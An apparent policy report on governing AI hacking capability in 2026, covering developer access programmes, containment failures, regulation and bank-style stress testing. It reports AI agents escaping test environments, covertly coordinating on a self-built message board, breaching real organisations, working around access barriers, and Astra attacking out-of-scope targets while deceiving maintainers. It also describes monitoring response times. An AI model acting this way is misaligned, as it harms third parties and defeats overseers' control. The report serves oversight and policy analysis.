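Anthropic at first restricted a whole model. In April 2026 it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defence, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Nobody else could use it, even for work unrelated to security.

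Project Glasswing gave only selected partners access to its model, so criminals outside the programme could not jailbreak it. The programme's safety depended on choosing trustworthy partners and on those partners protecting their access. The restriction also left most defenders without the model. OpenAI gave far more people access to Astra, so it relied much more than Glasswing did on refusals and classifiers, which it knew were imperfect.

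The two companies' approaches to access have since become more similar. By August both were releasing some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic folded Project Glasswing into a larger verification programme with three tiers of access. This replaced a single list of partners with a system that can give different users different permissions, much as Daybreak does.

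Google also restricts access by user. Riley reports that it gave vetted defenders first access to its Gemini 4 Argon model in September, and Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* compares the vetted access Google offers for another model, Flash Cyber, with Daybreak and Project Glasswing. These restrictions don't show which test results led Google to adopt them.

### When a test reaches real systems

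A test of hacking ability can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Developers weaken a model's refusals to see what it can do, which leaves only containment and the model's own restraint to protect the outside world. Both failed at OpenAI in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced both models' cyber refusals for the test.

The investigation also found that the agents had built their own message board. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages there, and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that its ordinary production safeguards would have prevented the break-in. This is reassuring about customers' use of the models, but much less reassuring about future capability tests, which require turning some of those safeguards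 off.

Other developers had similar failures. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and by 19 August Axios was referring to incidents reported by every major AI laboratory, which would include Google. Claude models breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The UK institute also disclosed unauthorised actions by agents in its own tests, so the problem extends beyond companies racing to release a product.

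OpenAI changed its schedule as well as its security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an immediate pause in research runs where frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

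OpenAI wrote its new containment rules on the assumption that some barriers will fail. It designed its networks so that taking over one machine or service isn't enough for a model to reach the internet or other internal networks. It also has its own models continuously attack the barriers in simulations. Before employees could use Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use.

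OpenAI now monitors all training and tests that involve tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should stop the work. This could take an hour in total, which would probably have been fast enough to interrupt GPT-6.2 Astra's five-hour attack on Zero Energy, but would be too slow to prevent a model from deleting a database. The monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

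Axios reports that OpenAI denied the new measures were simply a reaction to the break-in, and the sequence of events partly supports this. Astra's test results led to additional rules and delayed the release, but OpenAI attributes the two-week training pause to the need to strengthen its systems after the break-in. The break-in, an accident during a capability test, therefore influenced the training schedule more than the test results did.

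Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model became too capable for the company to control, but it withdrew that promise in February. In August it told Axios that its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. The breaches it had just disclosed make that claim hard to accept without more evidence.

### Does Astra stay within its task?

After July, OpenAI tested whether Astra would repeat its predecessors' behavior. It added a honeypot to the hardest ExploitGym tasks: an easier target in the surrounding software that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, although it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs and so usually had a reason to try the easier target.

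Astra did less well with everyday restrictions. In simulated office work, models met barriers such as a message denying them access to a file. Astra looked for a way around these barriers in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these cases were low-stakes, but they show that Astra's perfect honeypot score doesn't extend to every kind of restriction.

To test whether Astra would stay within scope, AISI gave it difficult simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the results of Astra's actions, so it could not reach any real system. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked targets outside the challenge, for example by writing malicious code for open-source projects and inventing identities to deceive their maintainers. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off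 limits, Astra did this in only 2 of 500 runs.

AISI later reported that a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off completed an attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The increase from 12% may reflect changes in the scenarios or in how AISI counted attacks.

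Astra thus looked much better than its predecessor in OpenAI's test and much worse in AISI's. Skill may explain part of the difference, because if AISI counted only completed attacks, a weaker model could have tried just as often and failed. The tests also differed in where they put the targets, with OpenAI's next to the assigned task and AISI's on a simulated internet. OpenAI did not train Astra on honeypots like those in its test, but it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during training. Astra may have learned not to tamper with the test environment without learning to leave third parties' systems alone.

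The effect of AISI's clearer instructions is encouraging because any operator can write them. Requiring the model to ask for permission is less dependable. Astra often asked before acting, but it sometimes went ahead after only automated replies, even when its reasoning showed it had recognised them as automated. It is uncertain how often Astra would do this on real systems, because it often suspected that the test system was simulated.

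### The models of November

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber and rated it Critical, up from High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. In the honeypot test without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber's rate fell to zero. OpenAI still limited the model to selected Daybreak Red customers at first and by default accepted programmatic requests only from networks it had approved. It evidently thought it still needed to control who could give the model instructions, even though the model rarely went out of bounds in the test.

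Riley also reports that neither GPT-6 Cyber nor Astra got past fully hardened targets in what he describes as OpenAI's own challenge set. If the set is OpenAI's, the company itself must be distinguishing "fully hardened" systems from the hardened browser and operating system that Astra broke.

GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol followed later in the month, and OpenAI classified both as Critical. It had rated GPT-6 Sol only High in September, so the Critical level had spread beyond the most capable line of models in about two months. OpenAI adjusted the new models' refusals to compensate for their weaker resistance to jailbreaks. According to thezvi, it also planned to offer reduced refusals at launch only to Daybreak Red users, a smaller group than it had chosen for GPT-6 Astra.

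OpenAI's framework has no cyber level above Critical, so a far more capable model would receive the same classification as Astra. Mowshowitz suggests a higher level may be necessary. OpenAI can still tighten refusals or access when a new model tests badly, as it did with GPT-6.2, but no higher capability threshold requires it to.

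## What do governments require and test themselves?

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran most of the tests on Astra and decided which safeguards were good enough. A government can get involved by setting duties for developers, testing models itself or checking developers' claims. The European Union has legal powers to do all three but few people to use them. Britain has no such powers, though it does have experienced testers.

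| Rule or body | Legal force | What it asks for on cyber |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act is binding, the Code voluntary | An evaluation, reported to the regulator |
| California, SB 53 | Binding | Adherence to the developer's own published framework, and published summaries of its risk assessments |
| New York, RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Adherence to the developer's own published framework |
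| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | An independent audit |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and an outside auditor |
| American and British institutes | Voluntary | Access to models, by agreement |

### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, providers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail or misbehave). They must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The article doesn't specify any hacking test or pass mark.

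The Code of Practice sets out the detail, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. It makes cyber offence one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Its definition covers both uplift and autonomy, since it includes models that lower the barriers for attackers or increase the damage they can do, for example by automating the discovery of flaws. Signatories give the regulator their safety framework and, before release, a report on the model with its evaluation results. The public may get only a summary, and only where publishing one helps to assess or reduce the risk.

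The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the company searches and finds nobody qualified. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described outside testing as a duty under the Act itself. Her description goes further than Article 55, which requires adversarial testing but doesn't say that outsiders must do it. The difference could matter for Meta, which has not signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed.

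### How the Commission has used its powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Commission's powers, which include demanding documents, obtaining access to models for evaluation and ordering corrective measures. The Commission can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million.

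The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By early October it had sent more than 30, on subjects from copyright to cybersecurity. Virkkunen told ECO that the largest companies had to explain how they used outside experts and how they monitored models after release. On 6 November the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about models that had escaped their test environments, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Virkkunen acknowledged that the companies had reported incidents, but said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

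Virkkunen described requests for information as the first step, after which the Commission could open an investigation. Some news reports, such as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, call the requests themselves an investigation. When the October requests became public, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty, as Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* noted.

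It is also uncertain whether the Act covers the escapes. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests under real-world conditions, and some legal experts think the exemption covers the July break-in. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but argued that they start to apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Under this reading, the Commission could respond to an escape but would have little basis for demanding better isolation beforehand. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly complain that regulators concentrate on the terms of a model's release and neglect how its developer contains and deploys it.

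The AI Office is also small, with about 125 employees according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and they cover far more than hacking. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people working on general-purpose models alone by 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, the organisation that scored developers' frameworks, advised the office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models.

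Testers may have to wait for access to a model even when they have a legal right to test it. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the American government restricted exports, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again.

### The American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how involved outside evaluators were. The law lets developers choose their own tests and thresholds.

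SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is narrower on cyber than most developers' thresholds. It covers an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the same figures OpenAI uses in its governance framework. A cyberattack counts if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A model that helps people do the same damage seems to fall outside that clause, so the law addresses autonomous capability and largely leaves out uplift.

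A developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development, and such commitments are hard to violate. The penalty also gives developers a reason to make the next version of their frameworks vaguer.

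New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but neither state prescribes a cyber evaluation. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. California's 2026 measures, AB 1405 and SB 813, concern who may audit or verify AI systems.

### Federal testing and the White House accord

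At the federal level, developers cooperate by agreement. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Companies are not legally required to keep these commitments.

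CAISSI, the federal testing centre, also depends on cooperation to test closed models. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole told a congressional subcommittee that many developers had voluntary channels to the centre, and cited agreements from May for the government to review models before release. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, which the developers fund, and he urged lawmakers to build on these channels instead of creating new institutions. The centre can test open-weight models without such an agreement once developers publish them. In November 2025, for instance, the centre, then called CAISI, evaluated the hacking ability of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models.

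The government has a stronger tool in export control. In June, the Commerce Department required licences before any foreign person, including those living in the United States, could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic withdrew both models because, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, it couldn't quickly separate foreign users from Americans. The order was reportedly a response to the models' hacking ability. It restricted them far more abruptly than any state law would have, but it also cut off defenders in allied countries without notice.

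### Britain's testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute cannot order developers to hand over their models, but they have given it unusually good access. It received Claude Mythos Preview early, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, and later tested a newer version of it. Help Net Security reports that the institute also ran OpenAI's models on the Zero Energy range with their safeguards disabled. An ordinary customer could not have run that test.

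Developers have reasons to cooperate. The institute has run cyber tests since 2023, so it can compare a new model with earlier ones, and a government body's assessment is more useful to a developer than its own, even if it is only credible and not favourable. But a developer that expected an embarrassing result could refuse, delay access or offer a few days instead of a few weeks. The arrangement works best with companies that want outside scrutiny, which may not be the companies that need it most.

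Legal powers don't guarantee that a government can test a model. Britain tested Mythos Preview by agreement in April, before the EU's enforcement powers had begun, and the EU then waited months for access. A law helps when a company is unwilling, but it doesn't supply testers or override another country's export controls.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. The testers reported their findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

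On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 did not reach the last stage, running code of its own choosing, on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading closed models reached it on an average of 20. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed every step in one run, which showed that a model anyone could soon download was able to take over a small, weakly defended network by itself.

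The testers ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, and they based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, so an ordinary criminal might get more help from it than from a stronger model that refuses to help.

The assessment appeared four days before Moonshot planned to release the parameters, but neither institute had the power to delay the release. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot went ahead under a custom licence. A licence can forbid misuse, but it can't stop a criminal who has the parameters from running the model.

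### How far open-weight models trail

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI compared each open-weight model with the closed model that performed most like it, then counted the months between their releases. It measured performance on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on its cyber ranges.

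| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap in release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The last row lies outside the headline range. Open-weight models seem to be closer to the frontier on separate skills than on whole attacks, but AISI considers its cyber ranges weaker evidence because it has only a few. It also probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

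A gap in months can be converted into a gap in ability. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking task a model can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If open-weight models follow the same curve after a delay of d months, the length they can manage, as a share of the frontier's, is

2^(−d/4.7)

By this calculation, an open-weight model that lags the best closed model by 4 months would handle tasks about 55% as long, and one that lags by 7 months would handle tasks about 36% as long. The calculation assumes a steady trend, which Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 broke in April, and AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce that jump.

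If they do so at the same pace, a model comparable to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, would be available for download between January and April 2027. The NCSC also expects such models during 2027, but both dates are extrapolations.

Attackers are already using less capable models. The NCSC has seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The attackers combine automated penetration-testing tools with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models, and exploit known flaws more quickly and persistently than before. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised rates, a 100-million-token attempt on a range costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

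### Rules for the first developer are not enough

Suppose a law made the first developer to reach a dangerous ability hold back its model until it had strong safeguards. If an open-weight model reached the same ability six months later, the law would have given defenders six months to prepare. That delay would be useful because a vendor with early access to the withheld model could find and patch flaws in that time.

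But the second release could do more harm than the first, because the developer of an open-weight model can't recall it or control who uses it. A rule aimed only at the first developer would impose its strictest duties on the release that is easiest to control.

Comparisons with existing models make this worse. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. An open-weight developer could argue that its model adds little because Astra can already do the same things, even though Astra's safeguards prevent most people from using most of those capabilities. The baseline should therefore be the capabilities an attacker can obtain despite safeguards, rather than everything existing models can do.

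Laws cover developers behind the frontier unevenly. The AI Act's systemic-risk duties also apply to open-weight models placed on the European market. California's SB 53 exempts companies below a revenue threshold from most of its duties, however capable their models are. California also has much less influence over a company in Beijing than over one with offices in San Francisco, which it can fine.

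Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, can also shorten the gap. Meserole warned that this can transfer the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the new model if its developer releases it openly. Preventing outsiders from collecting a model's answers on a large scale is therefore one reason to restrict access, even when no single answer is dangerous.

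### Should developers judge their own thresholds?

Developers know their models best, but the company that judges whether a model has crossed a threshold also earns revenue from releasing it. Stelling and colleagues found few internal checks on this conflict of interest. Seven of the twelve frameworks they studied scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. It was often unclear who could veto a decision.

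The incidents of 2026 strengthen the case for outside scrutiny, because developers did not always know what their models had done. Apparently prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 test runs and discovered that its models had broken into three organisations. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google reported in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, partly by guessing login details that it treated as within the test's scope. An auditor who routinely sampled the logs might have found such cases earlier.

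Companies object that auditors would see trade secrets and unpatched flaws. That is a good reason to keep some findings out of public reports, but not to withhold them from an auditor bound to secrecy. Financial auditors already see information that could move a company's share price. The publication rules need care, and Meserole asked the government to clarify when it might have to disclose what companies voluntarily share with it.

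Security is a more serious objection. Auditors need access to a model with weakened refusals, and each additional organisation with this access gives thieves another target. Outside testers can also lose control of a model, as the British institute did, and Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen included independent evaluators among those whose agents had caused incidents. Auditors could reduce the danger by working inside the developer's secure environment, but they would then need to check that environment as well as the model, since the developer's containment may also fail.

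The shortage of expertise is the hardest objection to answer. Only a few people can judge whether a browser exploit is novel, and developers can outbid governments for them. Private testers such as Irregular have the skill, but they depend on developers for work and may hesitate to offend a client. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the auditor and charging the developer, but that would not create more experts.

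An auditor wouldn't always have to repeat a difficult attack. Exploiting a browser takes rarer skills than checking that a company ran the tests it promised, counted refusals properly and reported every failed containment. The few specialists with those skills could then concentrate on models near a threshold. However, a vague standard limits what an audit can show. If a framework refers to "many" hardened systems without giving a number, an auditor can confirm that the company followed its procedure but can't show that its conclusion was wrong.

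Some developers have accepted part of this case without being legally required to. In September, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could watch training and internal use, which a test just before release would miss. But a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can limit what they see or end the arrangement, so their independence would depend on whether they could publish an unfavourable conclusion without its permission.

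## How do banks and infrastructure operators test against severe attacks?

AISI's Zero Energy range had no security team, so it couldn't test how a real company's staff would respond to an attack. British banks have tested this on their live systems since 2014. In a threat-led penetration test, hired attackers try to break in while the bank's security staff, who know nothing about the test, try to catch them. In a cyber stress test, the bank instead assumes that an attack has succeeded and works out whether its customers could still make payments.

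A bank that does well in tests of detecting intruders may still do badly in tests of recovering from an attack. For example, it might catch nine intruders in ten but have no usable backups when the tenth gets through.

### Attacking a live bank

Suppose a bank processes salary payments for two million people, and its regulator asks for a test under CBEST, Britain's framework for threat-led penetration tests. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, the regulator first identifies the important business services to test, which are those whose disruption could threaten financial stability, the firm or its customers. Here it chooses salary payments. The bank lists the systems that the service depends on, then agrees with the regulator what the testers should try to do to each one, such as steal data, alter it or make the system unavailable.

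A small control group of senior staff manages the test from inside the bank, and nobody else there knows about it. In the online edition of the Bank of England's guide, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the regulators ask for the group to include people at the top of the chain for reporting security incidents, so that if the security team reports the attack, the report will reach someone who knows it is a test.

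The bank then hires a threat intelligence company and a penetration testing company, both of which must be accredited by the Bank of England. The intelligence company spends about ten weeks on the groundwork a real attacker would do. It looks for exposed machines, leaked data and details about staff, works out which criminals or states would plausibly target this bank, and writes attack scenarios modelled on real cases. Real attackers might prepare for months and break the law to learn about the internal network. The company can't, so the bank gives it some inside information to make up part of the difference.

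If the testers find a serious vulnerability during the test, they must report it immediately. The bank can fix it, and the testers can later simulate it so that they don't lose a way in by reporting it.

The testers attack the live systems that customers use, unless there is a legal or ethical reason not to. They try to capture "flags", objectives agreed in advance. At the invented bank, one flag might be the ability to redirect a salary payment. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets the EU's rules for such tests, acknowledges that attacking live systems can crash them or expose data. The control group can therefore halt a CBEST test at any time, and the EU forbids testers from deliberately interrupting an important service. In a scenario that ends in destruction, the testers may continue until they could do the damage, then stop.

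Testers who get stuck can receive a "leg-up", such as a login or access to an internal network, so they have time to try the later stages. This is reasonable because a patient attacker might eventually have got through without help. But a test that needed a leg-up at the start provides more evidence about the inside of the network than about its outer defences, much like AISI's test with the misconfigured router.

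After a test under the EU's rules, the attackers and defenders exchange written reports and replay the attack together, so the security staff can check what their tools recorded at each step and why nobody acted on it. The two sides also do "purple teaming", in which they work together on new scenarios or ones the testers didn't finish. After a CBEST test, the testers interview the security staff, score the firm's ability to detect and respond to attacks, and say what they think they could have achieved with more time and money.

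A CBEST test has no pass or fail result. After the test, the firm writes a plan to repair the weaknesses it found, the regulator comments on the plan, and supervisors follow the repairs for six to twelve months or longer.

### Who must take the test, and how often

Regulators usually request a CBEST assessment as part of their regular supervision of systemically important firms, those whose failure could damage the wider financial system. They can also request one after an incident, and a firm can ask for one itself. Assessments don't follow a fixed schedule. The four phases should take about 34 weeks, but the average project lasts 9 to 12 months, partly because hiring the two companies can be slow.

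In 2024 the regulators added STAR-FS, a similar test that complements CBEST and covers a wider range of firms. In the foreword to the Bank of England's *STAR-FS Implementation Guide* (2024), the regulators cite CBEST's success with the most important institutions. They are less involved in each STAR-FS test than in CBEST, which makes STAR-FS practical for more firms.

The European Central Bank (ECB) published TIBER-EU in 2018 as a common method for threat-led testing that national authorities could adopt. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made such testing a legal duty for the most important financial firms. The Commission wrote the detailed rules to mirror TIBER-EU, so a firm can use that framework to meet its duty.

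| Framework | Who takes the test | How often | Time for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBEST | Systemically important British firms, mostly at a regulator's request | No fixed interval | About 14 weeks, including planning and review |
| STAR-FS | A wider range of British financial firms | No interval set in law | Depends on the test |
| TIBER-EU | Firms chosen under each country's version of the framework | Set nationally | At least 12 weeks |
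| DORA | The EU's most important financial firms | Every three years, unless the authority changes the interval | At least 12 weeks |

DORA's testing duty covers systemically important banks, clearing houses, securities depositories, and the largest trading venues and insurers. It also covers payment companies that handled more than €150 billion of transactions in each of the previous two years. Authorities can exempt any of these firms if its risks don't justify a test, and they can add others.

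The EU also requires a team of outside testers to have a manager with at least five years of experience and two other members with at least two years each. Firms may use their own staff as testers but must hire outsiders for at least every third test. At the default interval of three years, a firm could go nine years between tests by outsiders. The large banks that the ECB supervises directly must always hire outside testers.

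### What the testers keep finding

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* summarises 13 assessments in which testers mostly posed as state hackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders. Many of the weaknesses they exploited were basic, such as machines missing current patches, weak passwords, accounts with more rights than their owners needed, and networks with too few internal barriers to stop an intruder from moving around. Some staff kept passwords in spreadsheets or open shared folders, and some help desks made little or no effort to check who was calling. Badly tuned alarms missed the early stages of attacks.

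The testers recorded 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. Each was a step in an attack, such as stealing a password or hiding a file from security software, rather than a complete break-in. The regulators don't report how many attempts failed, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate or tell whether it is falling.

The same firms rated their own threat intelligence above target in every area. The two results are a good reason not to rely on questionnaires alone, though they don't strictly conflict, since a firm can know a lot about its attackers and still store passwords in a spreadsheet.

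### Assuming that the attack succeeds

Cyber stress tests depend on an impact tolerance, the maximum tolerable disruption to an important service, which each firm sets for itself, usually as a length of time. If a bank sets a tolerance of 24 hours for salary payments, and a rehearsal shows that it needs 30 hours to restore the system from backups, it must speed up the recovery or find another way to pay people. British regulators expected firms to be able to stay within their tolerances by March 2025 in severe but plausible scenarios.

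In March 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches over the stability of the whole financial system, set its own tolerance, under which the system should be able to make payments by the end of the day they are due. This can be stricter than a firm's own limit. If an attack stopped the invented bank's payments at noon and the bank restored them at ten the next morning, it would be within its 24-hour limit, but the salaries due on the first day would be late.

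The table compares four stress tests. "Settlement" is the final exchange of money and securities that completes a trade.

| Test | Scenario | Participants | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, 2022 | Attackers change the recipients of retail payments at two firms | Volunteers, both systemic and smaller firms | A desktop exercise |
| Bank of England, 2024 | An attack corrupts data on the settlement of transactions | Volunteers that provide or use wholesale financial services | Modelled the impact and attended workshops |
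| ECB, 2024 | An attack badly damages the databases of each bank's core systems | 109 banks | Answered a questionnaire, with real recovery tests at 28 banks |
| Bank of England, 2026 | Disruption at a cloud provider and other outside suppliers | Volunteers among systemic firms | In progress |

In the 2022 scenario, an attacker with help from an insider altered payment details at two firms at the same time, and the firms discovered it outside business hours. Corrupted records are harder to recover from than a simple outage, because a bank that restarts quickly could send money to the wrong people, and its backups may be corrupted too. In *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test*, Breeden and Mackinnon (2023) told firms to arrange sources of clean data in advance, ensure that alternative payment systems could handle the extra volume, and agree how to take joint decisions at night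 and at weekends. They also recommended limiting the harm while payments were down, for example with emergency cash and larger overdrafts.

The committee had already acknowledged that rushing to recover by the end of the day could sometimes do more damage than missing the deadline. The test supported this view and also showed that a firm may be unable to restore its service until a supplier has recovered. In response, the committee revised its tolerance in March 2023 to allow for both situations.

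The 2024 test had three versions: a suspected attack, a confirmed attack and a longer one. The suspected attack may be the hardest to handle. If other firms disconnect from a bank that might be infected, they protect themselves but also stop transactions that the system depends on, and the bank may turn out not to be infected. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* lists a better understanding of disconnection among the main lessons.

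FIN.'s *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test* reports that participants had good models and response plans but didn't fully understand the committee's tolerance or how a disruption could turn into a financial crisis. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) reports that some wholesale services are so complex and specialised that customers may be unable to switch to another provider in an emergency, so customers need to plan for the disruption.

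The ECB's test was larger and more practical. Its scenario assumed that every preventive measure had failed. Tuominen (2024) explains in *Enhancing banks’ resilience against cyber threats* that the ECB took this approach because banks can't stop every attack. All 109 banks answered a questionnaire and submitted documents, and 28 also had to carry out a real IT recovery, prove that it had worked and receive a visit from supervisors.

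The ECB (2024) concluded that banks had plans for response and recovery but needed to improve them. It told banks to make sure they could meet their own recovery targets, and to assess more accurately their likely losses and their dependence on outside technology suppliers. The ECB used the results in its annual review of each bank, but they did not affect its guidance on how much capital a bank should hold.

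The Bank of England's 2026 test, CORST26, began in April. The Bank renamed its cyber stress tests to include "operational" resilience. The new scenario is a disruption at a cloud provider and other third parties. When many banks rent computing from the same company, one failure can hit them all at once, and none can repair it. Suppliers and other organisations that the Bank does not supervise can join its tests as observers and advisers, which could help with this problem. The Bank will publish its findings in summer 2027.

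### Rehearsing a crisis together

In SIMEX, a simulation that British financial firms and authorities run roughly every two years, participants must respond as a crisis unfolds, whereas a stress test gives them time to analyse what would happen. The 2018 exercise simulated a severe cyber attack and a long outage at one of the world's most important banks. Data Protection Report's *Bank of England cyber resilience exercise* (2019) reports that 29 firms and market infrastructures took part alongside the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury. It tested whether the sector's crisis plan would produce a coordinated response, and the organisers were satisfied that the sector could respond to a fast-changing disruption.

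The Bank of England has aligned the scenarios of SIMEX26 and CORST26, so it should be possible to compare what firms plan to do when they have weeks to think with what they do under pressure.

### Power grids and nuclear plants

North America's electricity industry has a similar exercise called GridEx. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, has run it every two years since 2011. Working from their own sites, utilities act out their response to a fictional series of cyber and physical attacks, while executives and officials discuss the larger decisions in a separate session. Because nobody attacks the real grid, GridEx can show whether operators know whom to call and how they would restore power, but not whether an attacker could get in.

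Britain's Cyber Assessment Framework, published by the NCSC, is a structured review rather than an exercise. Regulators use it to assess operators of essential services such as energy, water and transport. It has four objectives: managing security risk, protecting against attacks, detecting them and limiting their impact. Assessors look for signs of good practice to judge whether the operator has achieved each listed outcome. Regulators can set a target level for a sector. The NCSC updated its guidance on threat hunting and security monitoring in 2025. The framework covers more than a penetration test does, but an operator could convince assessors with its documents and still do badly in a real attack.

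Nuclear authorities write a "design basis threat", which describes the attackers a plant must be able to resist, including their numbers, equipment, skills and any help from insiders. The operator designs its defences against this threat and has to show that they work. In the United States, the design basis threat includes cyber attacks, and mock attackers test each nuclear power plant's physical defences at least every three years.

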